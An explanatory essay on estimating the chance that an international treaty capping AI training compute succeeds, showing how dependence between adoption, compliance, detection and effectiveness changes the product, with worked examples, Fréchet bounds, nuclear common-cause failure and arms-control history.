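# Estimating an AI treaty's chance of success when the steps depend on one another

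## The four links and the rule for multiplying them

The AI treaties that researchers and advocates now propose would commit states to limiting how capable the most advanced AI systems may become and to checking that every party respects the limit. No such treaty is in force. To forecast how far one would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, people often break the question into four links: whether states would adopt the treaty, whether they would comply, whether inspectors would detect a serious violation in time, and how effective the rules would be if everyone kept them. They give each link a number and multiply the four. The product is right only if each number assumes that the earlier links hold. Otherwise it can be badly wrong, even if the forecaster judged each link correctly on its own.

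### What the treaties would require

One of the most detailed texts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rule limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24, so the cap would immediately forbid training runs of a size that developers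 have already carried out.

Training on this scale needs specialised chips, and the draft requires states to move any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored buildings. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), states must also track new chips from the factory onward, restrict research that would undermine the cap, and accept challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections requested by another party. In the low-tech version of inspection described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

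Other proposals have the same outline but different numbers. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found suggested training thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, is a looser design. As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040.

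MIRI's own assessment shows why it is useful to forecast in steps. Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states implemented it today, but they also say that the political will to do so does not exist. A single overall probability would hide both judgements. Scher and colleagues add that the agreement could fail even after adoption, because some countries stay outside it or because states inside it run covert projects. The evidence on those dangers has little in common with the evidence on whether the United States and China will sign.

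### Each link as an event with a date and a test

A probability means little unless someone could, at least in principle, score it later against what happened. The dates and tests below are illustrative and apply to a MIRI-type treaty.

| Link | Event | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption (A) | The states whose participation the treaty needs bring it into force among themselves | By the end of 2030 | The United States and China have both formally accepted binding limits on training |
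| Compliance (C) | The parties keep the rules | First five years in force | No party trained above the cap or hid a large cluster, judging by all evidence that surfaces within a further ten years |
| Detection (D) | Inspectors would find a serious violation in time to respond | The same five years | In trials with deliberately hidden clusters, inspectors find them before a cheat could have gained a decisive lead |
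| Effectiveness (E) | Keeping the rules cuts the targeted risk by some fraction, compared with no restraint at all | The same five years | Independent assessors estimate the risk with and without the rules |

Two recent diplomatic steps between the United States and China fail the adoption test because neither limits training. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported a September agreement to create a channel for handling AI incidents, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported a November understanding about major military decisions. Plan A is harder to score. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said it would look less like signing a big treaty than like the constant staff contact between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second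 World War. The team's forecast of 5–20 percent covers Plan A "or something like it". Binding limits in force by 2030 would be a narrower event, so a forecaster who requires them should probably give a lower probability.

Compliance must be estimated over a stated period because agreements can break down over time. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the Plan A team's estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant yearly rate, that is about 28 percent over five years, so the same estimate gives a survival probability of 0.72 at five years and 0.52 at ten. Judging compliance also requires evidence from outside the inspection system. If the only test were whether inspectors had reported a violation, weak inspection would make compliance look better than it was,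 and the scoring itself would make the compliance and inspection links dependent on each other.

The hard part of detection is finding a violation in time. Gan models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind, both of them pausing, and asks how long the follower would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work. In an illustrative calibration, it would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed after one year and 5.7 months after two, because the stock of computing power keeps growing while research stands still. Detection within a year is therefore fast enough on the first day of the treaty but too slow later. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors notice ten months afterwards, it has already overtaken the leader. For the same reason, the number of chips inspectors can locate is not enough to determine the probability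 of detection in time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the scenario team's estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. That estimate indicates how small a hidden project would be at the start, but not when anyone would find it.

Detection is also a statement about what would happen. Where every party complies there is no violation to find, and D then describes the quality of the inspection system: had someone cheated, inspectors would have caught it in time. (A treaty that its parties keep for other reasons can cut risk without good inspection, so detection is not always a required step, but the four-link forecast treats it as one.)

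If R0 is the risk of catastrophe with no restraint and R1 is the risk when everyone keeps the rules, effectiveness is (R0 − R1) / R0. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race and 27 percent after a 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research, a cut of about two thirds. Effectiveness can also be read as the probability of E, the event that keeping the rules prevents a catastrophe picked at random from those that would have happened without restraint. This reading works as long as the treaty causes no catastrophes of its own.

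These figures are sensitive to assumptions well outside what a treaty text specifies. Gan puts the risk after a 24-month pause at 7 percent if the danger ends once the first country completes its development programme, and at 79 percent if each country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes. The length of the period also matters. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. Unless the treaty's research restrictions slowed that trend, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would after five years allow capabilities that take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to reach today.

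### The chain rule

The marginal probability of an event is its chance averaged over all circumstances. Its conditional probability is its chance given that another event has happened. P(C|A), the probability of compliance given adoption, is by definition P(A and C) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C|A), and repeating the step for each further link gives the chain rule:

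P(A and C and D and E) = P(A) × P(C|A) × P(D|A,C) × P(E|A,C,D)

The multiplication rule is an identity, so it holds however the links depend on one another and whatever order they are in. A forecaster who finds it easier to judge detection before compliance can swap the two, as long as each link's probability is conditional on the links before it in the new order.

Forecasters often multiply the four marginal probabilities instead, P(A) × P(C) × P(D) × P(E). This product is sure to equal the true one only if the events are independent, meaning that learning that earlier events happened does not change the chance of later ones: P(C|A) = P(C), and likewise down the chain. Without independence, the two products agree only if errors happen to cancel. Checking that each pair of events is independent is not enough. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these events are independent: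 the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Yet all three happen together with probability 1/4, while their marginal probabilities multiply to 1/8. A treaty could behave the same way if, say, inspection worked well only where states had both joined and opened their sites in good faith.

### A running example

In a hypothetical forecast, the probability of adoption is 0.20 and those of compliance, detection and effectiveness are 0.50 each. Their product is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025.

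Of 1,000 equally likely futures, the treaty comes into force in 200. If the links are independent, the parties comply in 100 of those, and the inspection system is good enough in 50 of the 100. In each of these 50 the rules remove half the risk, which is equivalent to removing all of it in 25. The expected reduction is therefore 0.025, or 2.5 percent, of the risk there would be with no restraint. If that risk were 10 percent, the prospect of a treaty would reduce it by an expected quarter of a percentage point. This calculation assumes that a treaty that fails at any link removes no risk, although a treaty with one minor cheat might still do some good. It also assumes, as a simplification, that the unrestrained risk is the same in every future.

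In the 800 futures with no treaty, nobody complies or cheats. For the marginal probability of compliance, 0.50, to cover those futures, "compliance" has to mean that the parties would comply if the treaty existed. On that reading, the futures might divide as follows.

| | Would comply | Would cheat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty in force | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No treaty | 340 | 460 | 800 |
| All futures | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

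The marginal probability of compliance is still 0.50, but states now comply in 160 of the 200 futures with a treaty instead of 100, which makes the probability of compliance given a treaty 0.80. It is higher because, in this table, the conditions that lead states to sign also incline them to comply. If the last two links stay at 0.50, the chance of success rises from 0.025 to 0.04. It would instead fall below 0.025 in a table where states sign mainly to slow a rival down.

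The opposite mistake is to adjust an estimate that is already conditional. Someone asked whether states would comply with an AI treaty may well imagine the treaty in place and answer with P(C|A), which can go straight into the chain. Several published estimates are also conditional. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence, which is explicitly conditional on the US executing the plan competently. Kokotajlo's figure of roughly 15 percent for total catastrophe is conditional on Plan A. If it covers futures in which the deal starts and then breaks down, it already includes failures of compliance and detection, and multiplying by those links again would count them twice.

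### Dependence, recurring error and causal effect

"The links are correlated" can refer to three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Dependence between events is a fact about the world. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit on AI would probably all believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. If so, adoption is evidence of alarm, and alarm may also make states more willing to comply and to admit inspectors. Similarly, a crisis might raise the probability of every link, and a calm decade might lower it. The inference from adoption to compliance is plausible but uncertain, because two frightened governments might write a stricter cap and each still stand to gain by secretly exceeding it.

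Dependence can also be negative. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10 percent chance that a covert project under Plan A would both stay undetected and progress fast enough to win. Larger projects are faster but easier to detect, so multiplying the two marginal probabilities would overstate the danger.

A forecaster's recurring errors can spoil an estimate even when the events are independent. Suppose the true values of the last three links are 0.70 each, and a forecaster who is habitually pessimistic about governments says 0.50 each time. The true product of the three is 0.343 and the forecast is 0.125, too low by a factor of 2.7. Putting the right conditions on each question would not help, because the same pessimism would affect the conditional answers. Friedman's critique of Plan A is in effect that it makes this kind of error in the optimistic direction, because the scenario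 assumes that America has Chinese-style command over industry and that China has American-style openness to audit. Such optimism would inflate the estimates for adoption, compliance and detection. If forecasters instead know that they are unsure how trustworthy governments are, seeing a treaty adopted should raise their estimate of compliance. This is ordinary dependence, which the conditional probabilities can account for.

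One link has a causal effect on another if changing the first changes the second. In Gan's model, better detection increases compliance because a government that expects inspectors to catch a secret project in time has less to gain from starting one. Shared alarm could also make detection and compliance move together, even if neither affected the other. The test is to imagine changing one link alone, such as by doubling the inspection budget while every government's fears stay the same. If compliance improves, detection has a causal effect on it. Someone who only wants to estimate the treaty's chance of success can use the conditional probability without knowing why the links are related, but a negotiator deciding whether to pay for more inspectors needs to know whether better detection would improve compliance.

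## Calculating how far dependence moves the result

A forecaster who knows the four marginal probabilities but not how the links depend on one another can only place the chance of success within a range. The product of the four probabilities is one point in that range. Many analysts report only this product, because risk models commonly assume independence and few people examine the assumption (Iskandar, 2026, *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*).

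### The limits that hold whatever the dependence

In 1935 the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved the tightest possible limits on the chance that several events all happen, given only their marginal probabilities. For the four links, these Fréchet bounds are:

max(0, P(A) + P(C) + P(D) + P(E) − 3) ≤ P(A and C and D and E) ≤ min(P(A), P(C), P(D), P(E))

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) gives a short proof of the ceiling and the floor. The ceiling holds because the treaty can succeed only if states adopt it, so success can be no more likely than adoption. The same argument applies to each of the other three links. The floor holds because the chance that at least one link fails cannot exceed the sum of the four links' failure probabilities. If that sum is less than 1, the treaty has some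 chance of success.

In the running example, adoption has a probability of 0.20 and the other links 0.50 each, with effectiveness counted as an all-or-nothing event. The failure probabilities add up to 2.3, which is more than 1, so the floor is zero. The ceiling is 0.20, the smallest of the links' probabilities. The marginal probabilities alone are therefore consistent with any chance of success from 0 to 0.20, and their product, 0.025, is near the bottom of that range.

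Both ends of this range are logically possible. The chance of success would be 0.20 if all 200 of the futures with a treaty (out of 1,000) also had compliance, detection and effective rules. It would be zero if, for example, states only complied with rules too weak to matter.

The treaty's chance of success can't exceed the probability of its least likely link, which here is adoption at 0.20. Raising compliance from 0.50 to 0.90 lifts the product from 0.025 to 0.045 but leaves that ceiling unchanged. A forecast above 0.20 contradicts the forecaster's own figure for adoption, however strongly the links depend on one another. The floor, the lowest chance of success that the links' individual probabilities allow, is much harder to move. With adoption at 0.20, the other three links would each need a probability above about 0.93 to raise it above zero.

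The ceiling also depends on assuming that the rules remove either all of the risk or none of it. If they instead cut the risk by exactly half in every future, effectiveness cannot vary with anything else, and the expected reduction can be at most 0.10.

Knowing only the direction of the dependence is enough to narrow the range. Ferson and colleagues' rule for two events is that the chance of both happening is at least the product of their probabilities if the dependence can only be positive, and at most that product if it can only be negative. The rule extends to the treaty chain if it applies at every step. The treaty's chance of success is between 0.025 and 0.20 when each step is at least as likely given the earlier steps as it is on average, and between 0 and 0.025 when each is at most as likely.

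The marginal probabilities are also uncertain, and this can matter as much as the dependence. Suppose the forecaster knows only that the probability of adoption is between 0.10 and 0.30 and that of each other link is between 0.40 and 0.60. Under independence, the treaty's chance of success ranges from 0.006 to 0.065, a tenfold spread. With no assumption about dependence, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.30.

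Iskandar applies the same reasoning to more complicated models. When an analyst cannot defend any particular account of the dependence, the method searches all the joint distributions that fit the marginal information and reports the lowest and highest results. In Iskandar's illustrative decision model, the assumptions about dependence materially changed the results, and analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave narrower ranges. For a treaty, the full range avoids overstating what the analyst knows but is too wide to guide a decision, and narrowing it requires some claim about why the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

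### The covariance formula

For any two quantities X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

where E[ ] is the average over all futures. (The E for effectiveness is a different symbol.) The covariance, Cov(X,Y), is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]). It is positive when X and Y tend to be above their averages in the same futures, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low.

The formula applies to events if X is 1 in futures with a treaty and 0 in the rest, and Y is 1 where the parties would comply and 0 where they would not. E[X] and E[Y] are the marginal probabilities, and E[XY] is the probability of both adoption and compliance. In the earlier table of 1,000 futures, states adopted the treaty and complied in 160, so the joint probability is 0.16. The product of the marginals is 0.10, so the covariance is 0.06. Multiplying the marginals underestimates the joint probability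 when the covariance is positive and overestimates it when the covariance is negative. For a longer chain, the forecaster applies the formula again at each step, with X as the event that all the earlier steps succeeded. The formula also works when effectiveness is a fraction rather than an event.

A correlation coefficient is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. An event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 for adoption and 0.5 for compliance, so the correlation in the table is 0.06 / (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.3. This is stronger than it looks, because with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.50 the correlation can only range from −0.5 to +0.5. Ferson and colleagues point out that the correlation between two events often cannot reach −1 or +1, because the Fréchet bounds limit how far the events can overlap.

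### A crisis that moves all four links

Dependence often comes from a common cause. Suppose a serious AI crisis has a 0.2 chance of occurring before the adoption deadline and would make every link more likely to hold. The figures below are illustrative; the size of a real crisis's effect on the links would have to be estimated from evidence.

| | Chance | Adoption | Compliance | Detection | Effectiveness |
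|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Calm | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.475 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The averages match the running example exactly. For adoption, 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20, and the other columns work the same way. The model assumes that the links are independent once the forecaster knows whether there is a crisis, so within each row it is correct to multiply:

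- Crisis: 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.2304
- Calm: 0.10 × 0.425 × 0.425 × 0.475 = 0.0086

The chance of success is 0.2 × 0.2304 + 0.8 × 0.0086 = 0.053. Multiplying the averages gives 0.025, less than half of that.

The chain rule gives the same answer. Its conditional probabilities come from counting which of 1,000 futures survive each step.

| Futures remaining | Crisis | Calm | Total | Share in crisis | Chance of passing this step |
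|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 0.20 | |
| After adoption | 120 | 80 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After compliance | 96 | 34 | 130 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| After detection | 76.8 | 14.5 | 91.3 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| After effectiveness | 46.1 | 6.9 | 52.9 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

The chance of a crisis starts at 0.20. Adoption is six times as likely in a crisis as in calm, so a forecaster who learns that states have adopted the treaty should raise the chance of a crisis to 120/200, or 0.60. The probability of compliance given adoption is then 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.425 = 0.65. Compliance is further evidence of a crisis and raises its chance to 0.74, so the probability of detection is 0.70. After detection, the chance of a crisis is 0.84 and the probability of effectiveness is 0.58. The product 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.70 × 0.58 is again 0.053.

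Each of these adjustments is modest. Compliance rises by a factor of 1.30 over its marginal probability, detection by 1.40 and effectiveness by 1.16, but the three factors multiply to 2.12. The correlations between pairs of links are also small, from 0.03 (compliance and effectiveness) to 0.15 (adoption and compliance). An analyst would ignore correlations of that size in many kinds of data, but in this chain of four links they more than double the result.

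None of this happens unless at least two links respond to the crisis. If a crisis raised adoption from 0.10 to 0.60 and left the other links at 0.50, the chance of success would be exactly 0.025. If only effectiveness stayed at 0.50 and the other three links moved as in the table, the chance would be 0.046. A forecaster who expects a crisis to help with signatures therefore has to ask whether it would also affect what states do afterwards.

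The conditional figures are right for forecasting but can mislead a campaigner. The chance that the remaining three links hold, given adoption, is 0.265, mostly because adoption is evidence of a crisis. If a campaign doubled the chance of adoption in calm times, from 0.10 to 0.20, and changed nothing else, the extra treaties would all arise in calm conditions, where the remaining links hold with probability 0.425 × 0.425 × 0.475 = 0.086. Using 0.265 would overstate the campaign's benefit about threefold.

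### When stricter terms make adoption less likely

Dependence can also lower the estimate. Suppose negotiators are equally likely to produce a strict treaty or a lax one, and that strict terms would do more good if they held but are harder to get adopted. That second assumption needs evidence from real treaties. To keep the example short, "rules hold" combines compliance and detection.

| | Adoption | Rules hold | Effectiveness | Product |
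|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.054 |
| Lax | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.35 | |

Since the designs are equally likely, the true chance of success is the mean of 0.054 and 0.030, which is 0.042. Multiplying the three averages gives 0.30 × 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.079, which is nearly twice as high and exceeds even the 0.054 for the strict treaty, the better of the two designs. The averages match neither design, because much of the support comes from the lax text and much of the effect from the strict one.

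Here states adopt a strict treaty in 50 of 1,000 futures and a lax one in 250, so the chance that the treaty is strict falls from one half to one sixth if it is adopted. The probability that the rules hold if the treaty is adopted is 0.65, below its average of 0.75. The probability that the treaty is effective if it is adopted and its rules hold is 0.215, below its average of 0.35. The chain 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.215 gives 0.042, as before.

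Negotiators who can choose the design have no reason to average. With these numbers they should prefer the strict text, even though states are five times as likely to adopt the lax one. But the ranking depends on how effective weak rules are. If the lax treaty cut the risk by 0.20 instead of 0.10, its product would be 0.060, higher than the strict treaty's.

A real forecast may have to include both mechanisms. A crisis could make states more willing to accept strict terms, or it could push them to sign a hurried, lax treaty. Assuming that dependence always helps or always hurts would be a mistake.

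### Common-cause failure in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades because power plants rely on backups, such as a second cooling pump that should take over if the first fails. If the pumps are independent and each has a 0.01 probability of failing when needed, the probability that both fail is 0.0001. But a single fire, flood or manufacturing fault can disable both, which engineers call common-cause failure. Ferson and colleagues, citing a 1981 handbook by Vesely and colleagues, report that in practice such failures can often outweigh random breakdowns.

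The simplest treatment is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failure probability Q into two parts. A fraction β of it comes from a shared cause that disables every component in the group, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. For two pumps,

P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both pumps fail is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, about eleven times what it would be under independence. Adding a third pump would cut the failure probability a hundredfold under independence, to one in a million. In the beta-factor model, a third pump would only lower it to about 0.001, because the shared cause disables that pump as well.

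Treaty inspection has a similar structure wherever one method backs up another. Suppose satellites, chip records and site visits would each miss a hidden data centre 20 percent of the time. If their failures were independent, all three would miss it 0.8 percent of the time. If a quarter of each method's failures came from a shared cause, such as one agency misreading all the evidence, all three would miss it about 5.3 percent of the time. A forecaster who multiplied the three miss rates would then estimate the chance of detection at 99 percent when it was about 95 percent.

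For the four links of the treaty the effect runs the other way. Backup pumps protect the plant as long as any one of them works, so failures that cluster together are dangerous. A treaty succeeds only if every link holds, so for given marginals it is better for the failures to fall in the same futures and leave more futures with none. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that relations between the United States and China break down and that a breakdown ruins compliance, detection and effectiveness together. To keep each marginal at 0.50, each of these links must hold with probability 0.625 when relations survive, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.50. All three then hold with probability 0.8 × 0.625³ = 0.195, compared with 0.125 under independence. If adoption is independent of the breakdown, the chance of success rises from 0.025 to 0.039. (The exact form is necessary here because the approximation for pumps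 works only when failures are rare.)

Engineers decide which components share causes of failure before they assign numbers. They usually group components that are similar in task, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Treaty forecasters could group steps in the same way. Compliance and detection belong together because both depend on whether the host government cooperates. Effectiveness is probably less closely related to the other two, because it depends partly on how much computation a dangerous system needs, which no government controls.

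The numbers are harder to borrow because AI treaties have no track record, whereas nuclear analysts can estimate their parameters from plants' operating records and update them. Even for nuclear plants, a report from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warns that modelling uncertainties can sometimes lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure. A treaty forecaster who adds a shared cause should therefore test a weak version as well as a strong one.

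### What correlations leave out

A forecaster can skip the story about crises or breakdowns and state a correlation for each pair of links. Ferson and colleagues note that a single number can completely describe the dependence between two events, but the forecaster must specify which definition of correlation it uses. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, they show that a correlation of 0.2 puts the chance of both at 0.101 under one common definition and at 0.0695 under another, compared with 0.0638 if the events are independent.

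With three or more events, as in the coin example, pairwise figures do not determine the chance that all of them happen. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) derives the lowest possible value of that chance when every pair of events is independent. For the running example, the minimum is zero. The maximum is 0.10, the chance that adoption and any one other link both happen. So even if a forecaster could establish that every pairwise correlation was exactly zero, the chance of success could still be anywhere from zero to four times the product.

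The correlations in the crisis model leave the result just as uncertain. With the same marginals and the same six pairwise correlations, the chance of success could be anywhere from 0 to 0.11. It is zero if, among the 200 futures with a treaty, compliance alone fails in 70, detection alone in 40, effectiveness alone in 60, and both detection and effectiveness in the remaining 30. We can then divide the 800 futures without a treaty so that every correlation stays the same. The model gives 0.053 only because it assumes that a crisis accounts for all the dependence, an assumption that a table of correlations would not include.

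The standard tool for describing dependence in full is the copula, a function that combines the marginal distributions of several quantities into one joint distribution. Analysts can therefore choose the marginals and the dependence separately. The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. It is convenient because it needs only a correlation for each pair of quantities, but it also imposes a particular pattern on extreme events. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (2010) calls linear correlation a natural measure for normally distributed risks and a somewhat wider family, but argues that modern risk management has to go beyond it.

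The choice of model for the dependence matters if only extreme alarm would produce a treaty. Suppose alarm about AI in Washington and alarm in Beijing each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Either a Gaussian copula or a shared shock can produce that correlation. In the shared-shock model, the same events drive alarm to the same level in both capitals half the time, and the two levels are independent the other half. The table gives the chance under each model that alarm in Beijing is extreme when alarm in Washington is.

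| Level of alarm | Independent | Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | Shared shock, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10% | 32% | 55% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 13% | 50.5% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 50.05% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the more extreme the alarm in one capital, the less likely the other capital is to match it, and the chance eventually falls towards zero, whereas it never drops below one half under the shared shock. If a treaty required alarm in the top 0.1 percent in both capitals at once, the shared shock would make that about nine times as likely as the Gaussian copula would, even with the same correlation. Data from ordinary years could not easily distinguish the two models, because those years contain few extremes. A forecaster who thinks only an extreme event would bring the two governments to sign should therefore model that event directly, as in the crisis calculation,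 and give it its own probability.

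## Crises that raise several links at once

A forecaster who gives a crisis its own probability still has to estimate how much it would change the probability of each link. The crisis-and-calm calculation assumed that a crisis would raise all four. Nuclear history supports that assumption fairly well for adoption but poorly for inspection, at least in the first years after a scare. The AI agreements of 2026 have so far followed the same pattern.

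### How alarm could act on each link

A frightening incident is the most obvious possible source of the political will that MIRI's treaty now lacks. Governments would then weigh the drawbacks of a cap on training against a harm that voters had already seen.

Alarm could also improve compliance by changing what a state stands to gain from cheating. A state that exceeds a fishing quota keeps the fish while others bear most of the damage, but a state that secretly trains an AI system it might lose control of endangers itself as well. Finke assumes that no party to an AI agreement could switch off another's chips, so the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. Fear of the technology would add a reason to comply even when violations would go undetected, but only for a government that feared the technology more than it feared a rival developing it first.

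A crisis might improve detection by frightening governments into admitting inspectors they would otherwise refuse. Finke argues that belief in a high risk of nuclear war led states to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an unprecedented degree of control by an international body. President Kennedy, for example, reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would have ended in nuclear war at one in three or more. Intelligence agencies could also search harder for hidden data centres, which requires no one's consent.

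Effectiveness would rise if alarm led negotiators to choose a lower cap or tighter limits on research. But a serious accident would also be evidence that AI is harder to control than people had thought, and the same rules would then remove a smaller share of the risk.

Adoption requires leaders to stay alarmed only until they sign, while compliance requires officials and company executives to stay alarmed for years afterwards.

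### Guest's chain from alarm to signature

In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated how likely the United States and China were to negotiate a ban on training runs that carry a high risk of producing powerful misaligned AI. The estimate is an early example of an explicit chain of conditional estimates for an AI treaty. It starts from a "risk awareness moment", after which people are concerned enough about extreme risks from AI that extreme countermeasures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident, an influential speech or a gradual change of opinion could bring one about. Guest thought it about 90 percent likely that the agreement would require such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, and about 60 percent likely that it would require one among the general public too.

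The estimate assumes that these moments have happened among both elites and the public in both countries. Guest then gave a 60 percent chance that the United States and some of its allies would informally agree on what they wanted from a deal with China and, if they did, a 70 percent chance that serious negotiations would follow. Multiplying the two gives 42 percent, which Guest rounded to about 40. Guest was right to make the 70 percent conditional on that agreement, because by then the United States has accepted the idea of a deal and much of the difficulty is over.

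The 40 percent estimate also assumes that at least ten people work full time with the agreement as their main goal, and that their field accepts some loss of credibility and political capital in pushing for it. The figure is the chance of serious negotiations, not of a treaty. By "serious" Guest meant negotiations that would eventually produce an agreement unless a catastrophe or a point of no return came first. Guest did not estimate how likely the alarm was or how much time it would leave.

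Guest estimated that the diplomacy would take about four years from alarm to signature, with a 90 percent interval of two to eight years. Guest had in mind a roughly lognormal distribution, which forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If four years is the median, we can calculate how the date of the alarm limits the chance of adoption by the end of 2030, the deadline in the running example.

| Alarm in both countries by the end of | Years left | Chance of signature in time, if negotiations are serious | Multiplied by Guest's 40 percent |
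|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 2027 | 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 2028 | 2 | 5% | 2% |

The last column applies only if the alarm happens, so a forecaster would still have to multiply it by the probability of the alarm. It also covers only the steps up to signature. Guest estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that states would have the agreement in force, or mostly follow it informally, within six months of signing.

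That last figure looks optimistic beside Guest's own data. Guest reached the four-year estimate by adjusting a weighted average of 4.5 years across five groups of past agreements. In four of the groups, negotiations took between 2.9 and 3.9 years on average. The fifth covers richer countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and then had to conclude inspection agreements with the IAEA, which took them 9.4 years on average. Without that group, the weighted average falls to 3.3 years. In these data, the inspection agreements took far longer than the limits on weapons. Guest expected frightened governments to move faster than the historical averages and to settle the details of verification while they negotiated. If they didn't settle those details in time, the treaty would lack detection in its first years, when it would be most useful for building trust.

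Guest also estimated a 70 percent chance that if American policy elites had a risk awareness moment, Chinese elites would have one within a year of it. People everywhere would see the same accidents and read the same publications, and people in each country would treat caution in the other as evidence of risk. If elites in each country had a 0.2 chance of becoming alarmed, the chance of both becoming alarmed would be 0.04 under independence, but 0.14 using Guest's 70 percent. The link could be weaker, since Guest notes that officials in different countries may respond differently to the same event and that a government might play down its own fears. But alarm in one country might be enough, because its government could pay the other to join.

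All these numbers are one researcher's judgement. Guest looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements between countries come about and found none.

### The Cuban Missile Crisis

The usual example of a crisis that led to arms control is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles on the island and the two governments came close to war. Two agreements followed within ten months, but work on both had begun before the crisis.

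| Step | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | The United States proposed rapid links between heads of government in April 1962 | The two governments signed in June 1963, eight months later |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Talks on a test ban opened in October 1958; the United States and Britain tabled a partial ban in August 1962 | The three governments signed in August 1963, nine months later, and the treaty came into force that October |
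| Ban on all nuclear tests | The same talks | The governments failed to agree on inspections |
| NPT | The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in 1961 | States signed in July 1968, and the treaty came into force in March 1970 |
| American and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites | The two governments had argued about on-site inspection since the 1950s | The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed it in December 1987 |

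The crisis probably helped with adoption. On the day it ended, Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they should give priority to a test ban. Their messages had taken hours to arrive during the crisis, which made the case for a hotline hard to dispute. The test ban followed the crisis by only nine months, compared with Guest's four years, but talks had opened almost five years before the ban, so the negotiators could pick up an existing text.

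Detection did not improve in the same way. In the months after the crisis, Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the United States asked for eight to ten and later seven. Although they had just come close to nuclear war, the two governments never agreed on a number. They left underground tests, which seemed to require inspectors, out of the treaty and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside.

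Finke's account of the IAEA fits later events better, but with a large exception. The NPT brought inspectors into many countries, starting several years after the crisis. But it required inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the two governments with the most direct experience of October 1962 exempted themselves. An AI treaty would need inspectors inside the United States and China, and the closest nuclear precedent came 25 years after the crisis.

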